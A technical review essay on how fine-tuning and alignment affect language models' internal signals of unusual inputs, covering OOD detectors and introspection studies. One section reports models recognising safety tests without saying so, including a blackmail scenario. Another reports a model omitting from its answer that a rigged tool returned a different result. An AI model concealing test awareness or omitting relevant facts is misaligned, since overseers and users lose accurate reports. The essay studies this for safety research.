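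Two other findings support the same conclusion. The probe for swapped words also declined during fine-tuning, and swapping words leaves a text's length unchanged. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) examines detectors of AI-written text rather than topic or sentiment classifiers. In nine language models without fine-tuning, hidden states separated each model's own writing from human writing with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, even when the texts were matched for length. On text from generators absent from the training data, a probe on frozen hidden states, fitted to about 25 examples of each kind, scored 0.893, while a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 samples scored 0.831. Pretrained states therefore contain information about how typical a text is, apart from its length, and a heavily fine-tuned detector can generalise worse than a probe fitted to a few examples. However, the study attributes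 the fine-tuned detector's remaining success on new generators to the same pretrained signal, which means that fine-tuning had not erased it.

A simple, direct test would be to cut every IMDB review to the length of an SST-2 extract, measure the pretrained and fine-tuned detectors again, and see how much of the drop from 0.996 to 0.893 remains.

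## The view that fine-tuning sharpens the signal

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning made new classes easier to detect but changes of style and source harder to detect. Some researchers consider the first effect more important. They argue that a pretrained model represents many properties of an input, most of them irrelevant to any given task, and that fine-tuning amplifies the relevant ones. An input that differs in an important way should then stand out even if it otherwise looks ordinary.

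Suppose an assistant handles requests to book and cancel flights, and one direction in its hidden states reflects the difference. Before fine-tuning, bookings average −1 along this direction and cancellations average +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Requests for meal vouchers, which the assistant doesn't handle, average 0 with the same standard deviation. A Mahalanobis detector set to accept 95% of ordinary requests would accept 99% of the voucher requests, because they fall between two overlapping groups. If fine-tuning moves the two averages to −5 and +5 and changes nothing else, a detector set the same way would accept only about 0.2% of them.

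The benefit depends on where new inputs fall along this direction. A request to book a hotel might fall near −5, among the flight bookings, and the detector would miss it. A flight booking in text-message spelling would fall there too, because spelling doesn't affect its position.

### New classes in images

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from images. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) used two collections of small photographs that are hard to tell apart. The reference set, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes, including buses and pickup trucks. The unusual images came from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cars and other trucks. The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image model with the same kind of layers as a language model, to sort CIFAR-100 images into their classes. Its Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.96, compared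 with a previous best of 0.85. The researchers also scored about 0.96 when they sorted the images by hand.

The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because the earlier record came from a different model. In a second experiment, Fort and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of fine-tuning by comparing features from one pretrained transformer with and without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. They trained a small classifier on each set of features, using a few labelled examples of the unusual classes.

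| Examples per unusual class | AUROC without fine-tuning | AUROC with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.997 |

Fine-tuning helped most when examples were scarce. With 100 examples per class, the unmodified features did nearly as well, so they must already have held most of the distinction, and fine-tuning mainly made it easier to find. In a similar experiment on bacterial DNA, fine-tuning still helped with 100 examples. It raised the AUROC from 0.753 to 0.844 with one example per unknown class, and from 0.802 to 0.879 with 100. The pretrained DNA model may not have represented the differences between bacteria well enough for extra examples to compensate for the lack of fine-tuning.

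Longer training also improved detection on the photographs. A transformer that Fort and colleagues stopped training early, at 88.7% accuracy, had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.931, while one trained to 91.0% accuracy reached 0.955. In most of Uppaal and colleagues' RoBERTa comparisons, however, detection got worse with more training. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that small, deliberate pixel changes can make even the fine-tuned transformer score a CIFAR-10 image as ordinary, so the photograph results apply only to unaltered images.

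### New classes in large language models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested the question on the LLaMA language models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. For far OOD, they used texts from other datasets. For near OOD, they used requests to an assistant about banking or travel, treating half the classes of request as ordinary and holding out the rest. For example, requests to transfer money might be an ordinary class and questions about a balance a held-out one. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives the Mahalanobis AUROC.

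| Reference set | Unusual texts | 7B, frozen | 65B, frozen | 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups | Other datasets | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| SST-2 | Other datasets | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Banking requests | Held-out classes | 0.896 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| Travel requests | Held-out classes | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.980 |

Far OOD detection was nearly perfect before fine-tuning and remained so afterward. Near OOD detection improved greatly, with FPR95 falling from 68.0% to 4.5% for travel requests and from 56.8% to 23.1% for banking requests. A frozen model about nine times larger achieved roughly the same AUROC on banking requests as the small fine-tuned one, so scale can partly substitute for fine-tuning.

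Far OOD detection survived, which is surprising given how much it had worsened in RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their use of generative fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write the name of the class as text. Most earlier studies used discriminative fine-tuning, which attaches a new classifier to the network. When Liu and colleagues tried both methods on LLaMA with SST-2 as the reference set, every detector did better after generative fine-tuning, and the difference was largest for the distance-based ones. In their plots of the hidden states after generative fine-tuning, the ordinary texts formed clusters by class, but a clear gap remained between these clusters and the unusual texts.

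This result is promising for chat models because supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to write text. However, a class name is only a few tokens long, and the direct comparison covers only one reference set. Liu and colleagues also warn that detection can worsen if training goes on too long, especially with scores based on the model's output.

Their far comparisons also exclude IMDB when SST-2 is the reference set, because both are sentiment analysis tasks. Both also consist of film reviews, and the background shift between them is where Chen and colleagues saw detection worsen most. LLaMA's results therefore show that generative fine-tuning can preserve the difference between film reviews and unrelated texts, but not that it preserves the difference between two kinds of film review.

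Fine-tuning also made the model's output much more useful for detection. With 20NewsGroups as the reference set, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from 0.441 to 0.959. The frozen model had not learned to answer with a class name, so the probabilities it gave to those names were of little use. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from the hidden states, hardly changed, so the signal was already there before fine-tuning.

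### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

If fine-tuning teaches a model what ordinary texts look like, the change in its predictions should itself reveal whether a text is ordinary. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested this idea with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned and pretrained models give to the same text. Written so that higher scores mean more ordinary inputs, the score is

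$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{ft}}(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)} = \log p_{\text{ft}}(x) - \log p_{\text{pre}}(x).$$

(Zhang and colleagues put the pretrained model on top and omit the logarithm, so their high scores mark unusual texts.)

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on flight requests, and the two models give these probabilities:

| Text | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Score (base-10 logarithm) |
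|---|---|---|---|
| "Please book me a flight from Ouagadougou to Reykjavik on Friday." | $10^{-30}$ | $10^{-22}$ | +8 |
| "How are you today?" | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-10}$ | −2 |

Both models assign the greeting a much higher probability than the flight request, because the greeting is short and consists of common words. A detector that used either model's probability alone would therefore treat the greeting as the more ordinary input. The ratio of the two probabilities correctly ranks the flight request as more ordinary, because fine-tuning made the request a hundred million times more probable and the greeting a hundred times less probable.

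The ratio works because most of what makes a text improbable is common to both models. Let $d(x)$ be the general difficulty of a text, which depends on its length, rare words and so on, and let $g(x)$ be the amount that fine-tuning adds to its log probability. Then

$$\log p_{\text{pre}}(x) = -d(x), \qquad \log p_{\text{ft}}(x) = -d(x) + g(x),$$

and subtracting the first from the second leaves $g(x)$. This tracks resemblance to the reference set as long as fine-tuning raises the probability of texts like those it trained on more than that of others.

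There is also a theoretical reason to use a ratio. If a researcher knew the true probability of each text among ordinary inputs and among unusual ones, no score would catch more unusual inputs at a given rate of false alarms than the ratio of the two probabilities. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Nobody knows the distribution of unusual inputs, so Zhang and colleagues use the pretrained model in its place, assuming that unusual inputs will at least be meaningful human language.

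With 20NewsGroups as the reference set and SST-2 as the unusual texts, likelihood alone gave Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters an AUROC of 0.008, far worse than guessing, while the ratio gave 1.000. Some of this success may come from length, since $g(x)$ adds up over tokens and newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 texts. With IMDB reviews as the unusual texts, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 1.000. Length cannot explain that result, because the reviews are about as long as the posts.

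The ratio also helped with near OOD. The AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.993 on SNIPS, a collection of requests to a voice assistant, and from 0.821 to 0.917 on CLINC150. But an older method that also used CLINC150's class labels scored higher on that dataset, at 0.982. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 150 classes give that method a lot of extra information about what counts as ordinary.

The ratio can perform poorly when its assumptions don't hold. On text-message spam, it scored 0.866 while likelihood alone scored 0.960, because spammers misspell words on purpose and the pretrained model is a poor proxy for such text. Zhang and colleagues also tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. When they applied the ratio to the questions alone, the AUROC for separating mathematics problems from general yes-or-no questions was only 0.130. One possible reason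 is that fine-tuning often trains a model on the answers but not the questions, so it doesn't necessarily make ordinary questions more probable.

Scoring MetaMath's answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.751. The model often gave bizarre answers to unfamiliar questions. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it worked out what percentage of states have one and answered 30. But the same score did very badly on a legal chat model, with an AUROC of 0.131 on the yes-or-no questions, while a score based on the answer alone reached 0.888. A developer would need to know in advance which score suits the model.

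Like GNOME, the ratio requires both the original and the fine-tuned model, so it cannot show how much of the signal the fine-tuned model holds on its own.

### Fine-tuning around a frozen model

Developers can also adapt a model without changing its main network. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its vector with vectors for written class names. In prompt learning, the developer freezes the image and text networks and replaces a phrase such as "a photo of a" with trained vectors. With 16 training images per class from Caltech-101, a varied collection of objects, the best method cut average FPR95 from 37.96% to 5.94%. For narrower collections, such as pet breeds, detection was almost perfect before adaptation and remained so afterward.

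This is weaker evidence for sharpening than it appears. A method with no training achieved three quarters of the best improvement, reducing FPR95 to 13.86%, by comparing each new image with stored training images as well as with the class names. Most of the benefit therefore came from better information about the reference set, not from training. The image network also never changed, so its features could not have degraded, and we can infer little from this result about methods that update the whole model.

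### How the training recipe affects different detectors

If training sharpens the distinctions that matter for a task, a better classifier might also be better at detecting unusual inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. All 56 have the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but with different training recipes. The study applied 21 detectors to each version, using eight sets of unusual images.

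The standard version classifies 76.19% of images correctly. Among less accurate models, many of which had trained on images altered to fool them, detection improved with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among models at least as accurate as the standard version, the correlation was −0.082, so detection generally did not improve further with accuracy and may have declined slightly.

Results differed widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. How well a recipe suited a detector explained 21.05% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Only the kind of unusual image explained more, at 34.22%. Some recipes blend training images to improve accuracy, which compresses the model's features. This hurt detectors that rely on the model's output or on particular patterns of activation, while detectors that use distances or other feature statistics were more stable.

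Krumpl and colleagues also found that some detectors partly measure whether the classifier is right. The maximum softmax probability separated unusual images from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.907 when the ordinary images were correctly classified, but only 0.677 when they were misclassified. For the nearest-neighbour score, the figures were 0.891 and 0.840. Fine-tuning that improves accuracy can therefore raise the softmax AUROC without making unusual inputs look any different. This may be why Uppaal and colleagues saw the softmax score improve on RTE while the Mahalanobis distance got worse.

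The study compares ways of training a classifier. It does not compare a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version, so it cannot settle whether fine-tuning sharpens the signal. It does give a reason to distrust any answer based on a single detector.

### What stronger frozen models already separate

The case for sharpening rests largely on pretrained models being poor at detecting near-OOD inputs. Barkley and colleagues argue that this is becoming less true. They tested frozen models with a label-free Mahalanobis distance, which uses a single mean for the whole reference set, and with their own detector, ReSCOPED. ReSCOPED trains a small network to remove noise from the hidden states of ordinary inputs, then uses that network to judge how typical a new hidden state is.

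On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.791 for BERT. For Qwen3, a recent family of language models, it was 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.867 with 1.7 billion and 0.903 with 4 billion. Versions of BERT fine-tuned on the reference texts scored between 0.778 and 0.821, below every frozen Qwen3 model.

Image models show the same trend. With CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the unusual images, ReSCOPED scored 0.943 on DINOv3-L, a large frozen image model, close to the 0.96 that Fort and colleagues reached with fine-tuning. With the two sets swapped, an older frozen vision transformer scored 0.869 with the Mahalanobis distance, DINOv3-L scored 0.970, and Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformers scored about 0.98. Better pretraining therefore closed most of the gap between frozen and fine-tuned models.

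These results weaken the claim that good near-OOD detection requires fine-tuning, but not the claim that fine-tuning helps. Barkley and colleagues compare new frozen models with older fine-tuned ones, and fine-tuning the new models might improve them too. The comparison on CLINC150 also favors the frozen models, because none of the fine-tuned versions of BERT used the class labels. Training on labels should separate the classes, and the label-based method that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 0.982.

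Larger models did not always score higher. When the reference set was SST, the film-review collection behind SST-2, and the unusual texts came from other collections, frozen BERT scored 0.965 and the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.951. The best fine-tuned BERT scored 0.981. DINOv3-L also had room for improvement on harder image tests, scoring 0.865 and 0.908 on two sets of photographs chosen to resemble a 200-class reference set.

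### Were the Qwen3 models aligned?

Barkley and colleagues describe their models as "pretrained", but their Qwen3 results do not come from base models. The paper's appendix lists the checkpoints as Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen, the developer, gives Qwen3-4B's training stage as "Pretraining & Post-training" on its model card, advertises better alignment with human preferences, and names a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as the starting point. The card for that base model lists only pretraining. The smaller checkpoints also lack the "Base" suffix, so they are presumably post-trained too.

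The AUROC of 0.903 therefore comes from a post-trained assistant. This is direct evidence that a model's hidden states can still separate familiar requests from unfamiliar ones after alignment training, and do so better than BERT's. It counts against the strongest version of the erasure view, in which post-training removes the signal altogether.

This result does not show whether alignment strengthened or weakened the signal, because Barkley and colleagues did not test the base versions. Alignment would have weakened the signal somewhat if Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.95 on the same requests, and strengthened it if the base model scored 0.85. We also can't tell from the improvement between BERT and Qwen3, since those models differ in size, architecture and pretraining data as well. Running the same detector on Qwen3-4B-Base would be easy, because both versions are public and the detector needs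 no fine-tuning.

### The kind of shift and the reference set

Sorting the results by kind of shift removes much of the disagreement. Fine-tuning helped most clearly when the unusual inputs belonged to new classes within a familiar domain, such as held-out travel requests or unfamiliar kinds of object. It hurt most clearly when the task stayed the same but the source or style changed, as with long and short film reviews. The flight example shows how one process could produce both effects. Moving bookings and cancellations further apart makes a request for a meal voucher easier to detect. It doesn't help detect a booking written in an odd style, and may even hide one by spreading out the ordinary requests.

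LLaMA's far OOD results fit the pattern less well, because LLaMA lost almost none of its ability to separate newsgroup posts from other texts, while RoBERTa lost some. How much background information survives may depend on the training method or the size of the model. Fine-tuning LLaMA generatively on SST-2 and testing it on IMDB would help show whether the losses on pure background shifts are specific to small classifiers.

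The choice of reference set matters just as much for chat models. In nearly all the experiments that showed sharpening, researchers fine-tuned the model on the same reference set they then used to test it. In alignment, the training data and the reference set usually differ. A developer trains an assistant on a broad mix of conversations, and a bank might then want to detect customer requests that are unusual for a bank. That training doesn't specifically teach the model to separate transfers from balance enquiries, so the sharpening argument gives little reason to expect an improvement. It would predict one for distinctions that alignment does train, such as between requests to answer and requests to refuse. Qwen3's score on CLINC150 is closer to the bank's case, so it fits better with the signal having survived alignment than with alignment having sharpened it.

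## The view that the signal survives but is not reported

Qwen3's score on CLINC150 is consistent with the signal surviving alignment, but it does not show whether the assistant would tell a user that a request is unfamiliar. On this view, alignment training mainly changes how the model turns its hidden states into an answer.

Strong evidence for this view would come from testing one kind of unusual input on a model before and after alignment. The tests would need to find the signal in both the base model and the aligned model, and show that alignment changed how much the signal affects the model's answer. Most studies so far cover only part of this.

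### Names the model does not recognise

One simple kind of unusual input is a name that rarely appears in the pretraining corpus. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's language model Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then analyzed the model's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

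Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-entity feature responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to an invented film called "20 Angry Men". The same features worked for all four kinds of entity and separated known from unknown best in the middle layers.

Google trained these autoencoders on the base model, so the features come from pretraining. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the chat model also uses them by asking the 2-billion-parameter version 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write to that feature's direction, the model declined much less often than usual. The second result is better evidence, because strengthening the feature meant adding a vector about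 twice as large as the hidden state, which would never happen in normal use. Blocking the direction adds nothing artificial, so the drop in refusals suggests that the chat model was already relying on it.

This supports the idea that a signal from pretraining survives alignment, but here alignment made the model report that signal more often. A base model asked about an unknown player continues the text with a plausible guess. Google's training included examples of declining such questions, and Ferrando and colleagues think this gave an existing feature a new use. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment does not compare how well the features separate known names from unknown ones before and after alignment, so the signal could have grown or shrunk somewhat.

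In other results, the model's answers do not reflect the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and adjusting the features moved its answers only slightly. They also found a feature in the hidden states of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, just before the answer, that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model had not declined. The model therefore answered even though its hidden states contained some information about whether it would be wrong. A forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, similarly finds that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether the model will decline it.

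*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) comes closer to comparing a model before and after training. It identifies individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to particular entities, such as Barack Obama. For 190 of 200 entities, the neuron that ranked first before instruction tuning still ranked first afterwards. The way this model recognises familiar names therefore changed very little, although this is not quite the same as noticing unfamiliar ones.

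Instruction tuning can also improve a model's reports without improving the ability behind them. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tests whether models keep track of the people and things in a story. Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's scores on direct questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It had mixed effects on an indirect measure that does not require the model to answer a question, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

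### Recognising a test without mentioning it

The prompts developers use to test models differ from what real users write, so they are unusual if ordinary use is the reference set. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fits probes that separate real conversations from test prompts, including mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. In Olmo 3, the base model's hidden states already separated the two. The probes fitted after SFT, after DPO and to the final reasoning model pointed within about four degrees of one another.

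The models rarely mentioned this difference in their responses. Across six models, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.7, but another language model, grading the responses, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score for a prompt also correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the response mentioned a test.

This is one of the few comparisons that covers every stage from base model to aligned model, and it fits the survival view well. However, the signal can weaken even if its direction stays the same, because the two groups of prompts can overlap more along that direction. The models also weren't asked to comment on the prompts, so their outputs may have left out such comments only because the task didn't call for them.

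*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates hidden states into sentences. One language model describes a hidden state, and a second rebuilds the state from the description alone. The researchers at Anthropic trained the two models together to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original, which rewards descriptions that capture what the state contains.

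They applied this to a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its hidden states included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as test-aware. On seven of those ten, no response mentioned a test in writing. Among real coding sessions, 2 of 50 (4%) counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

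The 5% threshold is fairly easy to meet. If one description in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware, because each response has 50 chances to be miscounted. Stronger evidence for the measure is that it moved as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were within noise.

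The descriptions also often include false details, such as a historical source that the text never mentions, though the general theme is usually right. They can miss things too. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than had openly mentioned a test.

In another of their cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model told the user 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggest that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and those from the point where it wrote its answer refer to something being incorrect.

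These cases show that an aligned model can contain relevant information that its answer leaves out. Showing that alignment training caused the omission would require the same tests on a base model.

### Adding a concept to the hidden states

With natural inputs, researchers can only estimate what a hidden state contains. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with concept injection, in which a researcher adds a known vector to a model's hidden states and asks whether it notices anything. For the concept "bread", the vector is the hidden state for "Tell me about bread" minus the average state for the same request about other words. If $v_c$ is the vector for concept $c$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection, the hidden state $h$ becomes

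$$h' = h + \alpha v_c.$$

The researcher tells the model that a "thought" may be injected, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Control trials use the same prompt without an injection. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported it at the start of their reply, before they had written anything that could reveal it.

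Post-training affected the results. Some older Claude models tended to decline to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. Lindsey concludes that different kinds of post-training can draw out the same underlying ability to different degrees.

### How alignment changes the reports

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares base and aligned models. Most of its experiments use Gemma3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers, and inject up to 500 concepts at layer 37. A second language model judged whether each reply reported an injection, counting incoherent replies as "no". The researchers also tested the aligned model after suppressing the direction in its hidden states that leads it to refuse requests.

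| Version of Gemma3-27B | Reports with an injection | Reports without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Aligned, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Aligned with refusals suppressed, strength 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers carried no information. The aligned model reported far fewer injections, but it never reported one that had not happened, even at strength 4, where it detected about 38% of them. Suppressing refusals made it report most injections and raised the share in which it also named the concept from 4.6% to 24.1%.

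Signal detection theory, which separates a model's sensitivity from its readiness to say "yes", helps to interpret the last two rows. Suppose the internal evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for trials with an injection and one for trials without. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false positive rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With refusals suppressed, this gives $0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8$. A model with the same $d'$ that was cautious enough to report only 10.8% of injections would raise a false alarm in about 0.1% of control trials, which is close to the reported zero. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the model saying "yes" more readily, with no change in what it can distinguish. That is what the survival view would predict. For the base model, $d'$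 is about zero, so changing its readiness to say "yes" would not help.

The researchers suspect that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. To test this, they gave five aligned models further preference training on pairs of answers where the preferred answer described something like an internal state and the rejected one denied it. At strength 2, this improved detection in all five models, and false positives stayed near zero. Training the models to sound more emotional produced many false positives, so a more expressive style alone does not explain the gain.

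### The stage at which detection appears

OLMo-3.1-32B has public checkpoints from each stage of training, so the study could identify the stage at which the change occurred. The detection rate minus the false positive rate was −11.5 percentage points for the SFT checkpoint and +9.8 for the DPO checkpoint. SFT alone had taught the model to answer as an assistant but not to report injections accurately.

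A negative score means that the model reported an injection less often when there was one than when there was none. The scoring may partly explain this. Injections can garble a reply, and the judge counted garbled replies as "no", which would lower the detection rate but not the false positive rate.

The researchers then trained the SFT checkpoint further in several ways, each with the same 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

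| Further training of the SFT checkpoint | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with half the pairs swapped at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair swapped | −21.8 |

Training on the preferred answers alone did not help. The model had to learn to raise their probability relative to the rejected ones, and the benefit disappeared when the labels were random. A different loss function that also contrasts the two answers worked just as well (+14.3), so the effect is not specific to DPO. Applying DPO directly to the base model also worked (+8.4).

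The pairs were ordinary preference data and did not teach the model about injections. Training on any one of eight subject areas gave a positive score, from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual text, and leaving out any one area made little difference. More accurate reporting was therefore a side effect of preference training, much as RoBERTa's loss of style information was a side effect of training a classifier.

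DPO is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers applied it to Gemma's base model, the best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's aligned version. The results also depended on the setting that controls how far DPO can move a model from its starting point, and at one value OLMo showed no gain. The researchers did not identify why contrasting good answers with bad ones would help a model report a change in its own hidden states.

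### Evidence carriers and gates

A simpler explanation is that injecting any concept makes a model more likely to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds this in small models. An injection raised the score for "yes" just as much on unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, so the apparent detection reflected a general bias toward "yes".

In Gemma3-27B, the injections cannot work only by pushing the answer along a single line towards "yes", because reversing the vector would then push it towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between them in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported both injections.

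To find out how the model does this, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses transcoders, which are networks that express the calculations inside a layer as a large set of features. Researchers can then reset individual features and see what happens. The process they found has four steps:

1. The injection changes the hidden state at layer 37.
2. Features in the next few layers respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. The researchers call these evidence carriers. Each responds to only some concepts, so an injection of "granite" activates features related to geology, while others respond to more general things such as exclamations.
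3. The evidence carriers suppress other features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, which the researchers call gates. Gates are most active when nothing has been injected, and they push the model towards answering "no".
4. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model no longer defaults to "no" and reports an injection.

A small example shows how this can detect opposite injections. Let $s$ be the strength of an injection along one direction, which can be positive or negative. One carrier has the value $\max(0,s)$ and another has the value $\max(0,-s)$. The gate starts at 2 and loses whatever the carriers contribute, so its value is

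$$g = \max(0,\; 2 - \max(0,s) - \max(0,-s)) = \max(0,\; 2-|s|).$$

If the model answers "no" whenever $g$ is above 1, it reports injections of strength 1.5 and −1.5 but denies one of strength 0.5. Similarly, the activity of the strongest real gate falls as an injection grows in either direction.

Experiments on the features support this account. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the top 200 gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected no concept and set the gates to the values an injection would have produced, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The carriers are far more numerous, and each has very little effect. Resetting about 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

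The strongest gate responds much less clearly to injections in the base model than in the aligned one. This gate still works when the researchers suppress refusals, so it is not simply part of the refusal mechanism. They conclude that post-training develops the gates rather than just revealing a detector that was already complete. However, they examined both models using transcoders trained on the aligned one, which may describe the base model less accurately and so make its gates look weaker than they are. The base model's answers, which do not depend on transcoders, still support the same conclusion.

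Post-training appears to have built much of the connection between the injected vector and the model's answer, while refusal training made the model less likely to use that connection. The base model's hidden states contained the vector, since the researchers put it there, but the model could not reliably tell injections from controls. This result does not fit the view that alignment only hid a working detector. The view that alignment only erased information does not fit either, because alignment made the model better at reporting a change.

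The aligned model also seems to compute something close to a general novelty signal. The researchers took the average difference between concepts it detected and concepts it missed, and added this vector to the hidden states for ordinary prompts. The vector measured at layer 37, where the injection enters, made the model's replies more assertive but did not make them express more surprise. The vector measured at layer 45 also increased expressions of surprise. By layer 45, the hidden states appear to represent that something is out of place as well as which concept is present.

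### A signal that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct processed a first exchange, then removed the injection before asking whether anything had happened. This made the task harder because the model had to use what it had stored from that exchange to answer correctly.

By default, the model almost always denied the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states and summarising Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Someone who tried only the default prompt would have concluded that the model could not detect injections.

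The signal is easier to see inside the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They injected the concepts at layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injections and controls appeared around layer 48 and peaked at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

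The signal seems to survive until the model turns it into words. But all the models in the study were aligned, so the drop might already exist in base models. The logit lens can also mislead, because earlier layers do not have to represent "yes" in the same way as the last one.

The control questions give another reason for caution. Injections hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, which rules out a general bias towards "yes". But they shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, these answers shifted more than the answers about injections did. Some of the apparent detection may therefore come from injections shifting any answer the model is unsure of. This cannot explain all of the detection, because the model could often pick the right concept from a list of nine. With the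 best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, though it never identified "cats" or "bread".

The document did not help every model. Adding it lowered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's average accuracy on trials with and without injections from 75.2% to 37.9%. With a vaguer question, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct did best after meaningless filler text of the same length, reaching 84%. Prompts can uncover a signal that does not appear in the model's default answer, but it is hard to predict which prompt will do so.

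### An altered state is not an unusual input

Concept injection changes the model's hidden states without changing the text, whereas a garbled contract is strange text that the model processes normally. These results apply to unusual inputs only if strange text activates the same evidence carriers and suppresses the same gates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls concept injection a highly artificial setting and leaves open whether the same circuit does anything else.

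*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether they represent their own states or merely react to something irregular and then report it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes related evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. This is a serious problem for the claim that models can introspect, but it is encouraging for detecting unusual inputs, because a mechanism that does not distinguish the two kinds of change might respond to both.

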